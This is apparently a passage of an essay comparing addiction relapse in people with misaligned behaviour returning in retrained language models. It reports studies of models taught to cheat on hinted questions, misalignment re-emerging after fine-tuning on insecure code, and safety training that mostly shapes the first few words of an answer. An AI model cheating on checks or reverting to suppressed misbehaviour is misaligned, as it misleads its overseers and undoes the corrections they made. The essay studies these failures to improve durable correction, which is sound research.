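To test whether pressure brings back corrected behaviour, researchers would need to compare a corrected model with a copy that had never learned the behaviour. Suppose both misbehave in 1% of ordinary tasks. If a deadline raises the rate to 10% in both, pressure causes misbehaviour but hasn't brought back what the corrected model learned. If the rate rises to 10% in the copy and 30% in the corrected model, the extra 20 percentage points probably come from the earlier training. The tasks should also look unlike that training. If the model learned the behaviour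 on coding tasks, for example, the code in a new task could cause misbehaviour that seemed to come from the deadline.

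## How far the comparison between relapse and retrained models holds

A developer who knows how people relapse might expect a retrained model to do something similar. The argument has four steps:

1. Addiction treatment often leaves the old learning in place.
2. That learning returns with cues, old settings, stress or renewed exposure to the drug.
3. Retraining often leaves a model's old disposition in place.
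4. So the disposition should return under corresponding conditions.

In *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents*, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner liken people with addiction to AI systems that pursue a single goal and mislead anyone who stands in the way. They also suggest AI counterparts for several treatments. Editing a model's internal measure of reward would correspond to a medicine against craving, and offering it a less harmful goal to methadone. They mention that a single dose, a cue or stress can trigger a relapse, but don't ask whether anything similar could happen in a retrained model.

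*The Irrational Machine* (2025) likens the repair of a "neurotic" AI system to psychoanalysis. Its relapse prevention consists of safeguards and scheduled checks, which would make sense for any software with a fault that might recur, whether or not the repair resembled therapy.

### Are the premises true?

Experiments on extinction in animals support the first premise, but most patients, like the man in the clinic, never go through extinction. Retraining differs from both extinction and abstinence because fine-tuning a model on good answers teaches it another response to many of the same prompts. The closest equivalent in addiction treatment may be practice at refusing a drink.

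The second premise also holds in rats. The evidence in people is less direct, and a patient may drink for reasons that have little to do with old learning, such as boredom or being offered free beer.

Whether retraining leaves a model's old disposition in place depends on how developers do it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, taught an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. They then tried several corrections. To measure cheating, they took the questions that a model got right without a hint and counted how often a hint made it switch to the wrong answer:

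| Version of the model | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Before it learned to cheat | 26.1% |
| After it learned to cheat | 70.3% |
| Corrected by training it away from the bad examples | 44.7% |
| Corrected by fine-tuning on right answers to questions with hints | 5.9% |
| Corrected with PEARL, the researchers' own method | 2.0% |

The researchers then trained the corrected models further, either on the cheating examples or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. PEARL's corrections lasted best in most comparisons. But in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning on right answers held up better than PEARL against heavy retraining to cheat. So "often" is about the strongest word these results support in the third premise.

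The word "old" is also less clear for a model than for a patient. A model may have picked up a bad tendency in pretraining, lost it in safety training and shown it again after unrelated fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests this can happen when developers fine-tune a model on insecure code. In its example, the insecure-code model and the original pretrained model both assigned a much higher probability to a harmful answer than the safety-trained model did. If that is typical, some of what researchers call new misbehaviour is a return to an earlier state.

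### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if people and retrained models both keep old learning, different things may bring it back. A conclusion about what brings it back in models therefore requires either a mechanism that people and models share or separate evidence from models. If the evidence from models is strong enough, it supports the conclusion without addiction research.

Similar biology does not guarantee that a finding will carry over. CRF blockers worked in rats but failed in patients, although both have the stress system these drugs act on. Language models have far less in common with people than rats do, so there is even less reason to assume that findings about relapse apply to them.

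In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) argue that to demonstrate a shared mechanism, researchers must show that the machine's history caused the change, that only a process shared with people explains it, and that the result fits one theory of the human process better than its rivals. They consider inferences from machines to patients, but the same requirements apply to inferences from patients to machines.

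In an audit of 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, most of the studies compared the machine with an identical copy that lacked the relevant history. None ruled out that the machine was continuing patterns from its training text. Three tested a psychiatric theory against rival theories, but the results were inconclusive.

The problem of training text is especially serious for stress. GPT-4 gave much more anxious answers to a questionnaire after prompts describing a car accident or an ambush, but its training text includes many descriptions of how frightened people respond. It also includes many accounts of people who relapse under pressure. If a retrained model misbehaves after a prompt about a terrible week, it may be continuing the story in a likely way. Imitation of text can't explain why a rat presses a lever after a foot shock.

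Schulz and Scheuber also describe a case with better evidence of a shared process. High doses of amphetamine can cause a psychosis that looks like paranoid schizophrenia. The psychiatrist Solomon Snyder argued that this psychosis was a useful model of schizophrenia because the same medicines relieved both. The equivalent evidence for relapse would be a treatment that prevents old behaviour from returning in both people and AI models, preferably one that ordinary machine-learning theory would not have suggested.

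Even a shared learning rule may not be enough. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, studied how some language models link items within a prompt. One design, DeltaNet, uses the same rule that Rescorla and Wagner proposed in 1972 for conditioning in animals. For a single signal, it is

new strength = old strength + β × (outcome − old strength)

where β sets the speed of learning. If the outcome is zero and β is 0.5, each unrewarded trial halves the strength of the link, and after ten trials about 0.1% is left. Qiao proved that unrelated items later in the prompt cannot restore the link in a single memory of this kind, and found no recovery in trained models with several layers either.

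Qiao's result concerns links formed within a prompt, not dispositions that fine-tuning has put into a model's parameters. Still, it shows that a system can learn by a standard rule of conditioning without showing spontaneous recovery. Animals do recover extinguished responses, so their recovery must depend on something the rule leaves out.

Evolution may explain part of what is missing from the comparison. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, examine extinction as an adaptation as well as a psychological mechanism. An animal that finds no berries on a bush today may benefit from checking again next month, because berries grow back. If evolution favoured spontaneous recovery for reasons like this, we have no reason to expect it in a language model.

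### The triggers compared

The evidence from models differs between triggers:

| Trigger | How it works in people or animals | Possible counterpart in a model | Has anyone tested the counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | A stimulus that accompanied drug use provokes craving or starts a routine | A word or format from the old training examples | Yes, Dubiński and colleagues used a code template |
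| Setting | A place signals that the drug is available, or makes cues attractive again | The kind of work, such as a task in several steps instead of a chat | Yes, by MacDiarmid and colleagues |
| Stress | Noradrenaline and CRF restart drug seeking in rats; stress raises craving in people | A deadline or a threat of failure | Not by Dubiński, He, Huang, Luo or their colleagues |
| First dose | The drug recreates a familiar state, and the person may give up trying to abstain | Renewed training on bad examples, or an answer that has begun badly | Yes for renewed training, by Huang and colleagues and He and colleagues |
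| Passage of time | An extinguished response recovers, or cue-triggered craving grows | None if the parameters are fixed; otherwise further training or stored memory | Yes for unrelated further training, by He and colleagues |

The evidence is best for cues and settings, but the two are harder to separate in a model than in a rat. An experimenter can show a rat the same cue, such as a light, in two different chambers. For a language model, the cue and the setting are both text in the prompt, and a code template could count as either.

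A first beer is more like an answer that has already begun badly than like renewed training on bad examples, which is closer to moving back in with a supplier. PEARL, a training method from He and colleagues, builds on work by Qi and colleagues, who found that standard safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. If something gets the model past those words, it may carry on as it would have before that training. PEARL therefore starts some of its training partway through a bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. The card in the man's wallet has a similar purpose.

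Models usually change over time through updates. *CATA* (2026) reports that when a model unlearned several categories one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones had partly recovered by the end. The later rounds appear to have undone some of the earlier unlearning. A developer worried about this should therefore repeat the tests after each update, however soon it comes.

### Differences that matter

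A language model has no drug, withdrawal or stress hormones, so several of the main explanations for human relapse do not apply to it. A lapse also affects a model differently. When the man drinks a beer, the alcohol acts on his brain and he may learn from it. A bad answer from a model with fixed parameters can influence the rest of that conversation, but it does not change the model. It could make later lapses more likely if the developer used such conversations as training data.

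Fixed parameters also mean that nothing in the model corresponds to incubation. A copy left unused on a disk for a year will respond as it did before, apart from the random choice of words. Stored memory is an exception because, as Schulz and Scheuber note, some systems write notes for themselves and read them at the start of every conversation, so a record of yesterday's bad answer could affect today's. Misbehaviour can also become more common over time because people start using the same model for new kinds of work.

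Researchers can run one model thousands of times under each condition, which helps them detect rare behaviour. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned, as in GPT-4o's code-format test, a test of 100 answers has a 66% chance of finding none, while a test of 1,000 has less than a 2% chance. Because every run starts from the same parameters, researchers also avoid Sutton's problem of high-risk people leaving the group early. But a thousand runs of one model are like a thousand observations of one patient, so researchers still need several separately trained models to learn how the training usually turns out.

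A developer can also restore a model to a version from before the bad training, which no one can do for a patient. This only works if someone saved that version and knows when the problem began. It also loses later improvements, and it won't help if the tendency came from pretraining.

Patients do have some control over their own lives. If the man wants to stay sober, he can walk home by another street and ask his sister to call in the evening. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner consider this kind of motivation essential to recovery. A model has no control over which prompts it receives, so developers have to block dangerous ones or train the model to handle them.

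### What if the comparison needs less?

A narrower comparison could still hold despite all these differences. Any system that ties learned behaviour to context may keep the old behaviour in contexts that later training didn't cover, even without a drug or a brain. This would explain why a rat in its old chamber and a model given a code template can both return to old behaviour.

One possible shared mechanism comes from latent-cause models of fear, such as the one in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (2022). In these models, an animal groups its experiences by their probable hidden cause. If it attributes the shocks to one cause and the later, shock-free trials to another, extinction teaches it about the second cause and leaves its fear of the first intact. The fear returns when a situation resembles those in which the animal was shocked. Dubiński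 and colleagues interpret their results somewhat similarly. They suggest that AI models learn "conditional personas", or different patterns of behaviour for different kinds of prompt, but nobody has shown that this process is the same as the one in animals.

Prasad's (2027) simulation in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* supports the general point about coverage. Prasad trained simple agents to move around a grid. Some received a shock on the short route to their goal and learned to take a long detour. Even after further training without the shock, they took the short route only 20% of the time, because they rarely went back to it and so rarely learned that it was safe. When Prasad temporarily penalised the detour, the figure rose to 90%.

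The same study included a version of addiction, in which agents earned a bonus for staying on a "drug" tile. When Prasad removed the bonus and continued training, the agents stopped visiting the tile entirely. Rats also stop pressing the lever when the drug stops, so this result doesn't rule out relapse. To test for relapse, a researcher would have to restore the bonus and see whether these agents returned to the tile faster than agents that had never received the bonus. The comparison group is needed because healthy agents in the study also developed the full "addiction" fairly quickly once they received the bonus. Prasad describes the results as analogies rather than clinical equivalents.

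### What addiction research adds

The narrower comparison is plausible, but ordinary machine-learning theory already makes most of the same predictions without needing a theory of addiction. A language model learns which words are likely after a given prompt, so corrective training should have the most effect on prompts like those used in that training. Huang and colleagues derived faster relearning from the mathematics of fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues had already described the rebound effect in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024).

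Machine-learning research also suggests remedies that relapse research could not. For example, Luo and colleagues found that weight decay, which keeps shrinking a model's parameters during training, sped up the loss of the internal ability behind a suppressed behaviour. Pulling the parameters towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented that loss.

Addiction research is more useful as a source of conditions to test, since a developer might not otherwise think of combining a deadline with an old cue. It could also provide independent evidence if it correctly predicted something that machine-learning theory did not. But its predictions can be misleading. Pavlov's dogs took longer to recover a reflex after more extinction, which might suggest that more corrective training makes a bad disposition slower to return. Ji and colleagues found that models with more good training got worse faster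 when they were later trained on a few bad examples. The tests differ, since the dogs were only rested and not retrained, but a developer who relied on the dog result would have been too confident.

In animals, occasional rewarded trials during extinction slow the return of the old response when rewards resume. The equivalent for a model would be to include a few bad examples in its corrective training. This would be risky to adopt without a test, because Dubiński and colleagues found that a training mix with only 5% insecure code made models misbehave when a prompt asked for Python formatting. Researchers could train one copy of a misaligned model on only good examples and another on the same examples plus a few bad ones, then compare how often each copy misbehaves when asked for Python formatting and how quickly each relearns the bad behaviour.
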